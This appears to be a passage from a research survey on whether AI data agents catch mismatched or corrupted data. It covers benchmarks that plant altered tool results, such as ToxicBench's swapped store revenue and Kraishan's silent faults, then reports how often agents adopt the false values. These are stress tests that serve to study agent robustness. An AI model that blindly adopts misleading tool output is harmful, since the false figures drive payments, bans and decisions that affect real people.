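Overall accuracy was also a misleading measure of how much hints mattered. Without hints, agents never discovered that the award numbers in a dataset about US government spending were damaged. Yet leaving hints out changed each model's overall accuracy by at most 4 points, and two of the three models did slightly better.

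The researchers had replaced some characters in those numbers with look-alikes, such as the digit 0 with the letter O. In each of two tables, they independently changed each character that had a look-alike with a probability of about 0.1. Such a character still matches if it is unchanged in both tables or changed in both, which has a probability of 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. If an award number has five such characters, the probability that all five match is 0.82⁵, or about 37%. An exact join would then silently lose nearly two-thirds of the awards.

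Claude Sonnet 4.6 made an average of 53.5 tool calls per attempt on this dataset with the hint and 39.4 without it. Gemini 3.1 Pro made 48.9 with the hint and 22.7 without it. Without the hint, both returned wrong answers, stopping early because nothing in the output showed that the join had failed. Counting the awards before and after the join would have revealed the loss.

In *Fail Loudly*, Yan, Deng and colleagues (2026) found a similar failure in which a join dropped an entire year. They examined 580 zero-scoring attempts by an agent called DS-STAR on three other benchmarks. In 405 of these (70%, or 38% of all 1,054 tasks), the agent returned a normal-looking wrong result without reporting a failure, even though it already had a step for checking its work.

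### When the benchmark contains the mismatch

Some apparent errors by agents are errors in the test. *ELT-Bench-Verified* (Zanoli, Giovannini and colleagues, 2026) audited a benchmark in which agents copy data from several sources into a warehouse and reshape them into new tables. An agent using Claude Sonnet 4.5 had produced 46 of 203 tables correctly (22.7%).

The researchers examined 81 failed tasks, which contained 660 columns that didn't match the reference answers. Claude Opus 4.5 investigated each column by writing and running alternative queries, and a data engineer reviewed its reports. They attributed 442 of the mismatches (67%) to the agent and 218 (33%) to the benchmark. Benchmark errors affected 67 of the 81 tasks.

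Several benchmark errors were mismatches of scale or definition between the agent's work and the reference answers. For example, the agent gave a country's growth rate as a fraction, 0.0441, while the reference answer was a percentage, 4.41. The task didn't specify which to use.

Another column required the number of football matches won in "the 2010 season". The agent used the 2009/10 season and the reference used 2010/11, but the phrase could also mean the calendar year 2010. In ordinary work, the agent would do best to ask which was meant or to say which season its figures cover. The benchmark compares only the values, so it gives no credit for a caveat.

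Zanoli and colleagues corrected the scoring program and removed 30 columns whose reference answers they could not reliably repair. They kept the ambiguous descriptions, because agents also face unclear requests in practice. The same agent then got 66 tables right (32.5%).

Most of the failures remained, however, and many were real mismatches that the agent had overlooked. The agent caused 157 of the 660 column mismatches by using the wrong type of join, which typically dropped valid rows or created combinations that should not exist. The audit shows that the original benchmark overstated the agent's weakness, but it does not show that agents combine data reliably. Other benchmarks may contain similar errors, so some of the silent failures that Yan and colleagues counted could be correct answers.

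### What has not been tested on the newest models

No benchmark described here tests the newest models on all the conditions that matter for unprompted noticing:

| Source | Newest models tested | Does the agent combine sources? | Is the flaw left unnamed? | Are caveats scored? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and Arifuzzaman | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | In some tasks | In the versions without hints | Yes |
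| Gu and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Pro, o4-mini | No | Partly; the model gets a list of five kinds | No |
| Hasegawa and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.1 | In some tasks | Yes | No |
| *Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?* | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Yes | In the versions without hints | No |
| Jia and colleagues | Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol | No | No | No |

The best evidence that agents reliably notice mismatches is for units. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 almost never missed a unit mismatch, though this evidence comes mainly from one set of climate data. The evidence is weaker for old figures, which only some agents recognized. Models have clearly overlooked damaged identifiers and totals listed beside their parts, even when the data contained clues. Differences in definition have been tested least, perhaps because a benchmark needs one correct answer and an unclear definition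 allows several.

These results could soon be out of date. On the benchmark that Zanoli and colleagues audited, replacing Claude Sonnet 3.5 with Sonnet 4.5 in the same agent raised the share of correct tables from 1% to 22.7% under the original scoring. In the table above, the newest models tested with a flaw that nobody pointed out are GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and later models may notice much more.

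Measuring whether agents notice mismatches on their own would require giving them pairs of sources with a mismatch that nobody points out, along with otherwise identical pairs without one. The first set would show how often agents notice a mismatch, and the second how often they report one that isn't there.

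## What agents do after checking, and how wrong data become wrong actions

An agent that notices a mismatch can still use the wrong figure. On DiscRun-Bench, Claude Haiku 4.5 mentioned 57% of the hazards that its instructions didn't name, but mentioning a hazard doesn't determine what an agent does next. To study what agents do, researchers plant an error in a tool's output and follow the agent to its final answer or action.

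### Noticing an error and recovering from it

*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) tested six models in 1,920 trials on 24 tasks that take several tool calls, such as booking travel or managing files. In most trials, a program introduced a fault into one call, and later calls worked normally. Some faults were loud, meaning the agent received an error message because the call timed out, the tool had disappeared, or a parameter had a new name. Others were quiet, meaning the tool returned a normal-looking but wrong value, such as a number off by 20% to 60% or a list missing an item.

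Agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials with a loud fault and 58.8% with a quiet one. They also reported problems in 26.8% of trials where the tool had worked, so some of the apparent successes may be luck. Write d for the chance that an agent really detects a fault and f for this background rate. If agents that miss a fault still report a problem at the rate f, the observed rate is d + (1 − d)f, and therefore

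d = (observed rate − f) / (1 − f).

This gives about 88% for loud faults and 44% for quiet ones. A mismatch between two sources is a quiet fault because the database returns exactly what the agent asked for.

Kraishan then counted an agent as having recovered if the simulated environment ended in the same state as in a fault-free run by the same model. Agents recovered in 55.6% of trials where they noticed the fault and 55.7% of trials where they didn't. This comparison is misleading because it mixes types of fault, and quiet faults are hard to notice but often leave the environment unharmed. Among trials with the same type of fault, the odds of recovery were about 1.5 times as high when the agent noticed the fault as when it didn't. After Kraishan also accounted for which model was running, the ratio fell to about 1.3, which could be due to chance.

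The measure of recovery is also noisy, since two runs without any fault ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time. It misses some harm as well, because an agent can read a wrong value and repeat it to the user in a report without changing the environment.

Two possible remedies didn't help. Models that reason at length before answering noticed faults 9.3 percentage points less often than their ordinary counterparts. They changed their next action 10.4 points more often, but recovered no more often. A line in the prompt asking the agent to check each result also made little difference. Agents noticed 60.6% of quiet faults without it and 59.6% with it. Kraishan tested that line on only two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5, and all six models in the study are older than today's leading ones.

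Agents may also fail to use evidence they already have. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), Wang, Wen and colleagues had Claude read and annotate 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In 72% of them, an observation or message contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. A problem was flagged in 31% of all 95 runs, but no response removed the error. Because the study covered only failed runs, these figures don't show how often agents use such evidence successfully.

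*AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared runs on the same tasks with and without a change to one input. In the 30 runs reviewed where DeepSeek-V4-Flash failed a task it had solved without the change, the model rarely questioned the altered input and often passed on false information without checking it. In the paper's tests, rewriting a tool's description lowered success about four times as much as adding or removing a tool. A tool with a false description still runs, so the agent gets no sign that it has misunderstood the tool's output. A column with a misleading name causes the same problem.

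### Wrong results from correct tables

*When Tools Silently Lie* tests agents with a benchmark called ToxicBench. In one task, an agent has to find the store with the highest revenue. The table shows that it is Store B, with $450,000, but the altered tool result names Store A with the same amount. The agent can catch the error by rereading the table, which is still correct, but not by checking whether $450,000 is plausible.

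Not every run is affected, since an agent may use a tool that the program doesn't alter. For the runs in which the agent received an altered result, the researchers measure:

| Measure | Share of affected runs in which the agent |
|---|---|
| Checking | Obtains fresh, relevant evidence after the altered result |
| Adoption | Gives the wrong answer that the altered result supports |
| Blind adoption | Adopts that answer without checking or mentioning a specific problem |
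| Adoption after a check | Adopts that answer although it has checked |
| Recovery | Gives the right answer after checking or mentioning a specific problem |

Saying that a result "may need verification" does not count as a check or a recovery. A new calculation counts as a check even if the program also alters the new result.

The researchers ran a GPT model on 118 tasks in three agent frameworks, which are programs that connect a model to its tools:

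| Framework | Success with correct results | Success with altered results | Fall in points | Blind adoption in affected runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | 99% | 67% | 32 | 38% |
| smolagents | 98% | 59% | 39 | 53% |
| AutoGen | 92% | 66% | 26 | 27% |

The fall in success is averaged over all runs, but the alteration reached only 86%, 74% and 86% of them. If the other runs were unaffected, success among the runs it reached fell by about 37, 53 and 30 points. These drops are close to the rates of blind adoption, so most of the lost successes probably came from agents that accepted the first result they saw.

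In a smaller comparison on 34 numerical tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6's average success fell from 99% to 78%, while GPT-5.4-mini's fell from 99% to 49%. Success also depended on the kind of alteration. Averaged over models and frameworks, it was 96% when the alteration swapped the meanings of two columns, 59% when it attached a value to the wrong label, and 50% when it multiplied a total by some factor. All the tables had at most 12 rows, so an agent could easily have reread them.

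### A second attempt compared with an explicit check

The researchers next tested whether telling an agent to check its answer improves its performance. They used Claude Haiku 4.5 on the same 118 tasks and altered at most one result per task. In the methods with two attempts, they always scored the second answer.

| Method | Success with an altered result | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 89% | 17 seconds |
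| Two attempts, the second without seeing the first answer | 100% | 36 seconds |
| A second attempt that receives the first answer and has to check it | 90% | 34 seconds |
| The same, with a checklist covering units, filters, denominators and so on | 97% | 40 seconds |

Trying again worked best, but mainly because of the experiment's design. After the program altered one result, every later result was correct, so an agent could get the right answer on its second attempt without suspecting an error. An agent that sees the first answer may also stick to it.

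Scoring errors may explain part of the gap between trying again and checking. Two people reviewed the answers to 20 tasks, ten from the 118 and ten new ones. The reviewers and the scoring program both counted 20 correct answers for the plain second attempt. For the method that checks the first answer, the program counted 16 and the reviewers counted 20. The experiment therefore gives little reason to think that explicit checking is worse than a second attempt, and no evidence that it is better.

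Another experiment used 24 questions about three public tables and varied the evidence available to the second attempt. Agents whose first results had been wrong either started again or reviewed their earlier work, twice per question. When the second results were correct, 48 of 48 fresh attempts and 47 of 48 reviews gave the right answer. When the program again altered every form of the answer, none of the fresh attempts or reviews gave the right answer.

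In the hardest version of the benchmark, the program could alter results repeatedly, including those of later checks. In 101 of 1,572 runs, the agent checked and still adopted the wrong answer. In 78 of these, every relevant check had returned an altered result. The other 23 included at least one unaltered check, but the scoring program could find the right answer in only one of them. So most of these agents had not ignored good evidence, because their checks had returned more bad evidence.

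When the program altered every suitable result, agents checked in at least 90% of affected runs but still adopted the wrong answer in 3% to 38%, depending on the method and type of task. An agent's record can therefore contain a check for almost every answer even when many of the answers are wrong.

### Why trying again does not repair mismatched sources

Rereading a table can solve the problem in ToxicBench, but it doesn't help when the sources don't match. If York's table includes tax and Leeds's doesn't, every tool returns York's figures accurately, and the comparison with Leeds is wrong in the same way on every attempt.

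Suppose a faulty tool returns a wrong value 10% of the time, independently on each call. Two calls will both be wrong only 1% of the time, so agreement between them is good evidence. Repeating a call can't reveal a mismatch between sources, however, because the two calls will agree whether or not the figures are comparable. In record-linkage scoring, that agreement adds log₂(1/1) = 0 points in favour of the figures being comparable. To find out whether they are, the agent needs evidence that would look different if York's amounts included tax, such as a receipt or the shop's tax return.

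*AgentCheck* found a similar pattern for data that arrive without an error message. It records a run with working tools, then replays the run with one response changed, so that a developer can test a remedy against exactly the same fault. Its 120 scenarios include ten for each of 12 types of fault, and the five agents passed between 77 and 105 of them. The researchers then tried several remedies on Llama, the weakest agent. The numbers passed out of ten were:

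| Fault | No remedy | Automatic retry | All remedies together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timeout | 3 | 10 | 6 |
| Out-of-date value | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Contradictory values | 6 | 7 | 5 |
| Answer to a different question | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Empty result without an error | 1 | 2 | 7 |

Retrying fixed every timeout because the next call returned the real data, but it had almost no effect on the four faults that produce no error message. The combined remedies helped with empty results, but not with old or contradictory ones. The test used ten scenarios per fault and a single agent, so differences of one or two scenarios could be chance. The researchers suggest that an agent needs to check dates to catch old values and compare results across tool calls to catch contradictions.

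### Grading actions by their consequences

A wrong answer does damage only when someone or something acts on it. *Argo-Bench* (Tomitsuka, Raayatsanati and colleagues, 2026) tests that step by letting agents act in a simulated New York City food delivery company that handled 81 million orders in 2024. The company's data warehouse has 235 tables and about 7.5 billion rows. Agents search these tables and then submit decisions, such as which accounts to ban, how to spend a bonus budget or what figures to show on a dashboard.

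The simulator keeps a complete record of what happened, including which couriers stole food, and the agent never sees that record. The grader uses it to work out what each decision would have gained or lost. For bans, the cost C adds up the cost of reviewing each ban, the losses from fraudsters left in place and the profit lost from innocent people banned. The score is

100 × [1 − C / min(cost of banning nobody, cost of banning everybody)],

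with a minimum of zero.

In one task, 243 couriers make false refund claims together with regular customers. Banning no couriers costs $34,077, a review costs $2, and a typical innocent courier brings in $384. An agent that bans all 243 guilty couriers and 30 typical innocent ones has a cost of 243 × $2 + 30 × $386 = $12,066, and scores about 65 on the couriers. An agent can therefore catch every guilty courier and still lose about a third of the points by banning innocent couriers who resemble them.

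Tomitsuka and colleagues gave 14 models 210 tasks. The best results, with each model at its highest tested setting for reasoning effort, were:

| Model | Tasks solved (score of at least 95) | Average score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 34.8% | 59.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 27.6% | 51.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 28.6% | 51.8 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 24.8% | 49.5 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 17.6% | 36.8 |

The other nine models averaged below 30. Opus led the next three models by more than the choice of tasks would explain, but those three scored too close together to rank.

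The scores also measure skills other than handling mismatched data. One task asks for $9.6 million in cuts to courier bonuses, which exist to reduce the higher "surge" pay needed when couriers are scarce. GPT-6 Astra kept the bonuses that bought the most working hours, and its plan lost $86,281. Cutting all bonuses equally would have saved about $402,000. Opus worked out what the bonuses were for and saved $3.09 million.

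Each model ran each task only once at each effort setting, so a single success or failure may not repeat. All the tasks use the same simulated company, whose membership programme is based on assumptions with little outside evidence. Tomitsuka and colleagues work for TextQL, a company that sells data agents.

The main limitation for this report is that the simulated data exclude contradictory and outdated tables so that every question has a clear answer. Three consultants who helped with the design called this the biggest difference from their customers' systems. Agents could therefore do worse in a real warehouse, where two tables may disagree and no document explains which is right. The simulated tables can still mislead an agent that misunderstands what they record.

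### The location reports missing from the warehouse

In one task, an agent must count the location reports that couriers' phones sent each month, so that the company can plan the capacity of the service that receives them. The app sends a report at every event in a delivery, and every half hour while a courier is waiting for work. The data warehouse keeps all the delivery reports but only one per hour from each waiting courier. Every row in the table is accurate, but the table leaves out some of the reports the agent needs to count.

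Of 47 completed runs across the models and effort settings, 46 got all twelve months wrong, even when any answer within 1% of the true number counted as correct. In 29 runs, the agent counted the stored reports for January and submitted 13,575,751. The true number was 14,541,453, so a service built for the lower figure would be about 7% too small.

GPT-6 Astra recognized the mismatch from the minutes and seconds at which reports arrived. It wrote that its count didn't establish how many reports the app had sent, but filed the count anyway. A person who reads that caveat can delay the decision, but a program that takes only the filed number will set the capacity too low.

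Claude Opus 5.5 tried to correct the count, using 86 database queries and 32 Python calls. But it counted orders assigned to couriers instead of the events for which the app sends a report, and its result was 48.7% too high. This error was much larger than those of the agents that did nothing about the gap.

Only Claude Sonnet 5.5, at its highest effort setting, got the task right. It found that the warehouse stored reports from waiting couriers only on the hour, and used gaps in the report numbers to estimate how many were missing. Before filing, it compared the result with a separate count of the hourly reports.

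### Who counted as a member

Another task shows why a check must be able to expose the agent's particular error. The company sent customers discount offers in 11 campaigns and, for comparison, sent some customers a reminder without a discount. A dashboard has to show whether each offer paid off, separately for members and non-members, so the agent needs to know who was a member when each message was sent.

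The warehouse records membership in two places, as a contract with dates and as a history of payments. They diverge when a member's card payment fails and later attempts fail too:

| Time since the failed payment | Contract | Member benefits |
|---|---|---|
| First seven days | Active | Yes |
| From the eighth day until cancellation, after about three weeks | Active | No |
| After cancellation | Terminated | No |

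For about two weeks, someone who relies on the contract will count a customer who no longer has any benefits. The 47 settings of model and effort produced these results:

| What the agent published | Runs |
|---|---|
| The right table | 3 |
| Membership taken from contract dates, ending at termination | 12 |
| Membership taken from contract dates, ignoring termination | 12 |
| Other errors in the figures | 6 |
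| The wrong identifier for each offer | 4 |
| Nothing | 10 |

Agents that used contract dates up to termination wrongly counted 8,379 offers as sent to members and missed 715 that were. The net error of 7,664 is only 0.9% of the 861,125 offers sent to members, but in some dashboard rows that cover only a few hundred offers, the count was off by as much as 27%. The estimated benefit of an offer changed by up to $3,610 per 1,000 messages, and in one row it changed sign. A manager who trusted that row could drop an offer that worked or repeat one that lost money.

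The three successful runs came from Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol at their highest effort. Each rebuilt membership from the payment history and tested it against another table, which lists the orders that actually received a member benefit. Appendix I of the paper describes how they did this:

- Opus sorted orders by the number of days since the customer's last failed payment. Every order in the first seven days had a benefit and none did from the eighth day on, so it could read the rule directly from the data.
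- Astra assumed a seven-day extension. Without it, 1,823 orders on two sample days contradicted the reconstruction, and with it none did. Astra then found the same seven days in the contract data.
- GPT-6.1 Sol began with the contract dates and even filed a note defining members that way. It then checked 198,230 orders from one day and found 1,057 by supposed members that had received no benefit. A new version without the seven-day extension failed in the other direction, on 903 orders. With the extension, only seven contradictions remained, and it replaced its earlier note.

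Some unsuccessful agents made a similar comparison but drew the wrong conclusion. Claude Sonnet 5.5 at high effort found 1,363 orders on one day that fell within a contract but had no benefit. It tested two rules for when membership ends: ending it at the failed payment contradicted 976 orders, and ending it at cancellation contradicted 1,247. It chose the second rule, although both results showed that its definition was still wrong. Gemini 3.8 Flash found 33,032 benefits outside the contract dates and continued without resolving them.

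Opus at high effort found that 99.9% of orders with a benefit fell within its membership periods and treated this as confirmation. But a rule that counted every customer as a member would have scored 100%. Opus did not calculate what share of the orders within those periods had a benefit, which it needed to do to find people wrongly counted as members. In record linkage, the first check corresponds to recall (the share of true matches found) and the second to precision (the share of proposed matches that are true).

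### Matching totals with different dates

Checking that two totals match exactly can still fail to reveal a difference in definition. One dashboard measures the money the company withholds from restaurants in dollar-days, so $100 withheld for ten days counts as 1,000 dollar-days. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 agreed to the cent on the amount still withheld at the end of the year, $800,670.93. But Astra treated money as paid on the payment date, as the answer key did, while Opus used the date it cleared the bank. Opus's dollar-day total was 7.3% higher, and its list of the 20 largest cases contained a different restaurant invoice.

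Only 9 of 47 runs passed this task. Comparing the balances day by day can reveal the mismatch, but a year-end comparison can't because by then both methods have recorded the same payments. Correct formatting is also a poor sign of accuracy. Across all the dashboard tasks, 66.9% of the tables that had the required columns and layout scored zero for their values.

### From a misread record to a ban

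In a task about couriers who steal orders, the definition of a label determined which couriers lost their accounts. The agent had to review 308 couriers whom the company's fraud software had warned in the second half of the year but never banned. The instructions suggested learning from how the software had treated couriers in the first half.

GPT-6 Astra, at high effort, counted a first-half courier as a thief if the software had banned them or staff had confirmed a theft. It treated the rest as honest. But a courier without a ban may simply be a thief whom the software missed:

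| What the software did after warning a courier | Couriers | Actual thieves |
|---|---|---|
| Banned them | 203 | 199 (98%) |
| Didn't ban them | 456 | 254 (56%) |

Astra trained several statistical models on these labels and tested them on later data. The best models looked accurate because the test labels had the same flaw as the training labels. Astra noted that the labels were not independent proof of intent, but still used them to decide whom to ban. It banned one courier, who wasn't among the 78 thieves it was supposed to find.

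With a shorter prompt that didn't mention the software's history, the same model at the same setting compared delivery records with the locations of customers' buildings. It found 40 of the 78 thieves and banned no innocent couriers. Across all 47 settings, the average score rose from 8.8 to 32.0. The prompts also differed in other ways, so the bad labels may not explain the whole gain.

In another fraud task, two runs of Claude Opus 5.5 found the same evidence but acted on it differently. Both identified 98 restaurants with unusual refunds. At the highest effort setting, Opus checked who was claiming the refunds and how often, and recognized 72 of the restaurants as careless kitchens with loyal customers. It froze payments only to the other 26, all of which were fraudulent. At the next lower setting, it froze payments to all 98 without investigating further. The higher-effort run scored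 88.9 and the lower-effort run scored 9.4. An accidental pattern in the simulated refunds made the 98 restaurants easy to find, so the task mainly tested whether an agent would investigate further before freezing payments.

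## Checks to run before acting and when they are worth their cost

In Argo-Bench, the agents that published the correct membership table had first tested their reconstruction against a separate table of orders. An agent can run such checks routinely, starting before its first query. There is evidence for several of the steps below, but not for the sequence as a whole.

1. For each source, write down the grain, period, units, definitions, as-of date and population (whom or what the source covers). Enter "unknown" for anything that no document or person has confirmed.
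2. Write down what the action requires in the same terms, and compare.
3. Test whether the values of each table's key are really unique.
4. Compare row counts and totals before and after each join. If the keys are known, CalcG can work out the grain of the result without reading any data.
5. Test whether the values are plausible and whether the sources cover the whole period that the action concerns.
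6. Reconcile the result, which means comparing it with a figure for the same quantity obtained another way.
7. Act, repair, ask or stop:

| Situation | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| The checks pass, or the remaining doubts could not change the action | Acts |
| Evidence identifies the right correction | Repairs the data and repeats the checks |
| Somebody else knows the missing fact | Asks |
| Nobody can supply it in time | Stops and reports what is missing |

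The agent can also split an action, for example by paying the customers whose records agree and holding the other payments. Current systems are weak at asking for clarification. *Towards Reliable AI Data Scientists* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of data agents, lists missing clarification as one of four open reliability problems.

### An example with six faults

Suppose an online backup service was down for part of March. It has promised to refund customers one day's fee (1/31 of the March fee) for each day in March on which it was down. An agent has to calculate the refunds from two tables and pay them in pounds.

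Fees for March:

| customer | fee |
|---|---|
| K1 | 310 |
| K2 | 620 |
| K3 | 930 |

Failed connections:

| customer | day | device |
|---|---|---|
| K1 | 10 March | laptop |
| K1 | 10 March | phone |
| K2 | 10 March | laptop |
| K2 | 1 April | laptop |
| K-3 | 10 March | laptop |
| K-3 | 11 March | laptop |

A simple query joins the tables on customer, counts the failures and multiplies them by the daily fee. It returns 20 for K1 and 40 for K2. If a euro is worth £0.80, the checks change the total as follows:

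| Check | Fault | Total after repair |
|---|---|---|
| None | | £60 |
| Compare the units with those the payment requires | The fees are in euros | £48 |
| Test whether customer and day identify a row of the log | K1's two devices count as two days | £40 |
| Compare the log before and after the join | K-3 has no match among the fees | £88 |
| Compare the dates with the refund period | One failure happened in April | £72 |
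| Reconcile with the engineers' record of outages | K3's failure on 11 March was a mistyped password | £48 |
| No check catches it | K3 pays half price | £36 |

The refunds total £48 both after the currency repair and after the last check, but the amount each customer gets differs. With only the currency repaired, K1 would get £16, K2 £32 and K3 nothing. After all the checks, they get £8, £16 and £24. The agent therefore has to reconcile the refunds customer by customer. It also needs evidence for each repair, such as a shared email address that links K-3 to K3.

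The last fault goes undetected because the fee column holds list prices, and the company applies K3's discount only on the invoice. The engineers' record can confirm the days but not the fees. Comparing the fees with the payments received by the bank would reveal the discount. A second source must also be independent of the first. If the engineers had compiled their record from the same log, it would also have listed the mistyped password as an outage.

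Some of these checks are built into common software but switched off by default. The documentation of pandas, a Python library for working with tables, describes two options for joins. One stops the program if a key repeats in a table where it should be unique. The other adds a column showing whether each row came from the left table, the right table or both. This column is useful only with an outer join.

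In the refund example, the agent would declare that many failures can match one fee. This check would pass despite K1's duplicate rows, because they are in the log, where a customer number may repeat. The agent therefore has to test the log's own key for duplicates separately. Unlike SQL, pandas also matches empty keys with each other, so four log rows and three fees without a customer number would produce 12 meaningless pairs.

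### Standards for describing data

The first step is much easier if the publisher supplies the facts in machine-readable form. In its guidelines on units, SDMX (2025), the consortium behind a standard for exchanging official statistics, recommends splitting a complicated unit into separate fields. For example, "US dollars, constant prices, constant PPPs, reference year 2015, millions" becomes five entries. PPPs are exchange rates that adjust for price differences between countries. SDMX records the multiplier as a power of ten, so millions is entered as 6. A program can then compare two series field by field.

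Croissant, from the engineering consortium MLCommons, does a similar job for machine-learning datasets. About 700,000 datasets carry Croissant metadata, according to MLCommons (2026). The two standards cover different facts:

| Fact | SDMX | Croissant |
|---|---|---|
| Grain | Dimensions that together identify an observation | A key for each set of records |
| Joins | Shared lists of codes for areas, ages and so on | References from a column to a column in another table |
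| Time | Frequency and base period | Dates of creation, publication and change, and a flag for data that keep changing |
| Unit | Unit, currency, multiplier and price base | No property of its own |

A publisher can add a unit to Croissant metadata with a term from another vocabulary. However, MLCommons' *Croissant Format Specification* (2026) leaves recipients to interpret such terms, so an agent that recognizes only the standard properties may miss the unit.

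Even a filled-in unit can be incomplete. SDMX's example is gross domestic product (GDP), a country's output over a period. Most databases give its unit as dollars, when it should be dollars per year or per quarter. Suppose a country owes $120 billion and produces $25 billion a quarter. Its debt is 4.8 times its quarterly output, or 1.2 times its annual output. These ratios are equal when written as 4.8 quarters and 1.2 years, but without the units, a program comparing two countries with the same debt burden could report that one has four times the burden of the other.

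SDMX also recommends specific units for counts and percentages. If one series counts "inhabitants" and another "tourists", a program that adds only like units will not add them. Similarly, "percentage of labour force" is more specific than "%".

Structured metadata help little if an agent answers from memory. According to The Living Library's *StatGPT*, the International Monetary Fund's statistics department found that chatbots often give "reasonable" but incorrect official figures. In the department's own system, the language model writes a query to a statistical agency's database, and the user receives the published figure.

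### Missing or wrong metadata

When a fact is missing, the agent can look for it in the publisher's documents, test the values or ask the owner. Software can help with part of this. *Croissant Baker* (2026) describes a tool that generates metadata for datasets that cannot be uploaded, such as restricted medical data. But a column of fees alone isn't enough to determine whether the fees are list prices.

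If the fact remains unknown, the agent can repeat the calculation under each plausible reading. With all the other corrections made, the refunds above come to £48 if the fees are in euros and £60 if they are in pounds. If a manager has to approve only totals above £100, the agent can tell that approval isn't needed without knowing the currency, but it has to find out the currency before making the payments.

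Wrong metadata are more dangerous because they appear to answer the question, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely reported them on DiscRun-Bench. An ordinary program can compare the documented columns, data types, row counts and dates with those in the file. Croissant also allows a checksum, a short code computed from a file's contents. In its example of share prices stored in one file per year, only the files for past years have checksums, because the current year's file is still changing. If a past year's checksum no longer matches, somebody has altered or replaced the file, or the download is faulty.

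When the documentation and the data disagree about the format or the dates, the agent should go by the data. If they disagree about meaning, either could be wrong. For example, an amount that is documented as euros but looks too large might be in another currency, or it might be unusual but real.

### Data-validation tools

Companies that receive new data every night often run a fixed set of tests before any program uses the data. Two common tools for this are Great Expectations and Amazon's Deequ. A Deequ rule can require, for example, that a column be at least 99% filled in for rows where another column exceeds 10. Other rules check uniqueness, ranges and the distribution of values. If a batch fails, the system quarantines it and alerts an engineer, as *Will This Data Break My Task?* (2026) describes.

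Deequ can suggest rules from a sample of past data, but these rules describe what is usual, which may differ from what a program needs. *PrismaDV* (Chen, Phani and Schelter, 2026) illustrates this with an invented travel company. The suggested rules don't cover a completed booking with no email address, and the company's discount program crashes on one. The next night, the rules reject a batch because of the country code "GER", which the company's programs handle without trouble.

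PrismaDV uses a language model to read the program that will receive the data and identify what the program assumes, such as that every completed booking has an email address. It then writes rules for Deequ or Great Expectations. *An Agentic Retrieval Framework for Autonomous Context-Aware Data Quality Assessment* (Fadlallah, Mubrarak and colleagues, 2026) starts from a description of how somebody intends to use the data, because data good enough for exploration may not be good enough for an audit. In both systems, language models write the checks but ordinary code runs them, so the same data always give the same result.

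These tools mostly test one table at a time, so a column of fees in euros will pass every test if the fees have always been in euros. PrismaDV also discards any proposed rule that the sample fails. This removes many bad rules, but it can also remove the rule that would have found a mismatch already in the sample.

### Planning, checking and retrying: the PRVR experiment

Chen and Arifuzzaman tested whether a fixed procedure makes an agent report more of the hazards in its data. Their procedure, PRVR, has four stages:

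1. Plan: the model reads the task once and notes the goals, the files it may need and the topics its answer should cover.
2. Run: the agent works as usual with these notes, which it may override if the data contradict them.
3. Verify: a model reviews the submitted answer, and a program checks the format of the files.
4. Resolve: if the answer fails, the agent tries again with corrections or refers the task to a person.

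The comparison covered 39 combinations of task and instructions from DiscRun-Bench, with three runs of each:

| Agent | Average score | Share of hazards mentioned | Runs passed | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 46% | 0.32 million |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 with PRVR | 0.90 | 0.90 | 62% | 0.37 million |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 67% | 0.50 million |

Haiku's mention rate rose from 57% to 74% for hazards that the instructions did not name and from 76% to 93% for those they did. The procedure contained no information about particular datasets. With PRVR, Haiku outscored Sonnet at about a quarter of the list price, although Sonnet still passed slightly more runs.

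Chen and Arifuzzaman traced the gain in score to its causes:

| Cause | Change in score | Share of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | +0.103 | 57% |
| Accepting badly wrapped answers | +0.087 | 48% |
| Retrying after self-review | +0.011 | 6% |
| Tasks that went worse | −0.019 | −10% |

Almost half of the gain came from PRVR accepting wrapped answers that the original scoring program had rejected, not from noticing hazards. That share could be anywhere from 14% to 71% because the researchers could rescore only about 30% of the affected runs, so the figure for planning is uncertain too. They also could not measure how much the wrapping had affected the share of hazards mentioned.

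Retrying probably added little because the reviewing model received the answer and a format check but ran no tests on the data. If Haiku had missed a duplicate row, the review gave it no new evidence of the error. In ToxicBench, second attempts succeeded mainly because the tools returned correct results that time. Chen and Arifuzzaman suggest the review stage should run small tests on the output files, much like those in the refund example.

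Two weaker models did not benefit. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite kept straying from the task despite the plan, and GPT-4o-mini filled its working memory with tool output before it could submit a clean answer. Nobody has measured the effect of PRVR on Sonnet or any newer model.

### When a check pays

Each check takes time and sometimes raises a false alarm. Whether it is worth running depends on six quantities:

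- p, the probability of a mismatch
- d, the probability that the check detects a mismatch if there is one
- L, the loss that detection averts, after subtracting the cost of the repair
- c, the cost of running the check
- f, the probability of an alarm if there is no mismatch
- D, the cost of the delay that a false alarm causes.

Without the check, the expected loss is pL. With it, the agent always pays c, still suffers the loss if the check misses a mismatch, and sometimes pays for a false alarm. The check is worth running if

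pL > c + p(1 − d)L + (1 − p)fD.

Subtracting p(1 − d)L from both sides gives

p·d·L > c + (1 − p)·f·D.

Take a large supplier payment that nobody can recover, and a draft shopping list that a manager will read and can easily correct. The figures are invented:

| | Payment | Draft list |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a mismatch, p | 2% | 2% |
| Detection rate, d | 80% | 80% |
| Loss averted, L | £100,000 | £5 |
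| Cost of the check, c | £20 | £0.10 |
| False-alarm rate, f | 10% | 10% |
| Cost of delay, D | £300 | £2 |
| Expected benefit, p·d·L | £1,600 | £0.08 |
| Expected cost, c + (1 − p)·f·D | £49.40 | £0.30 |

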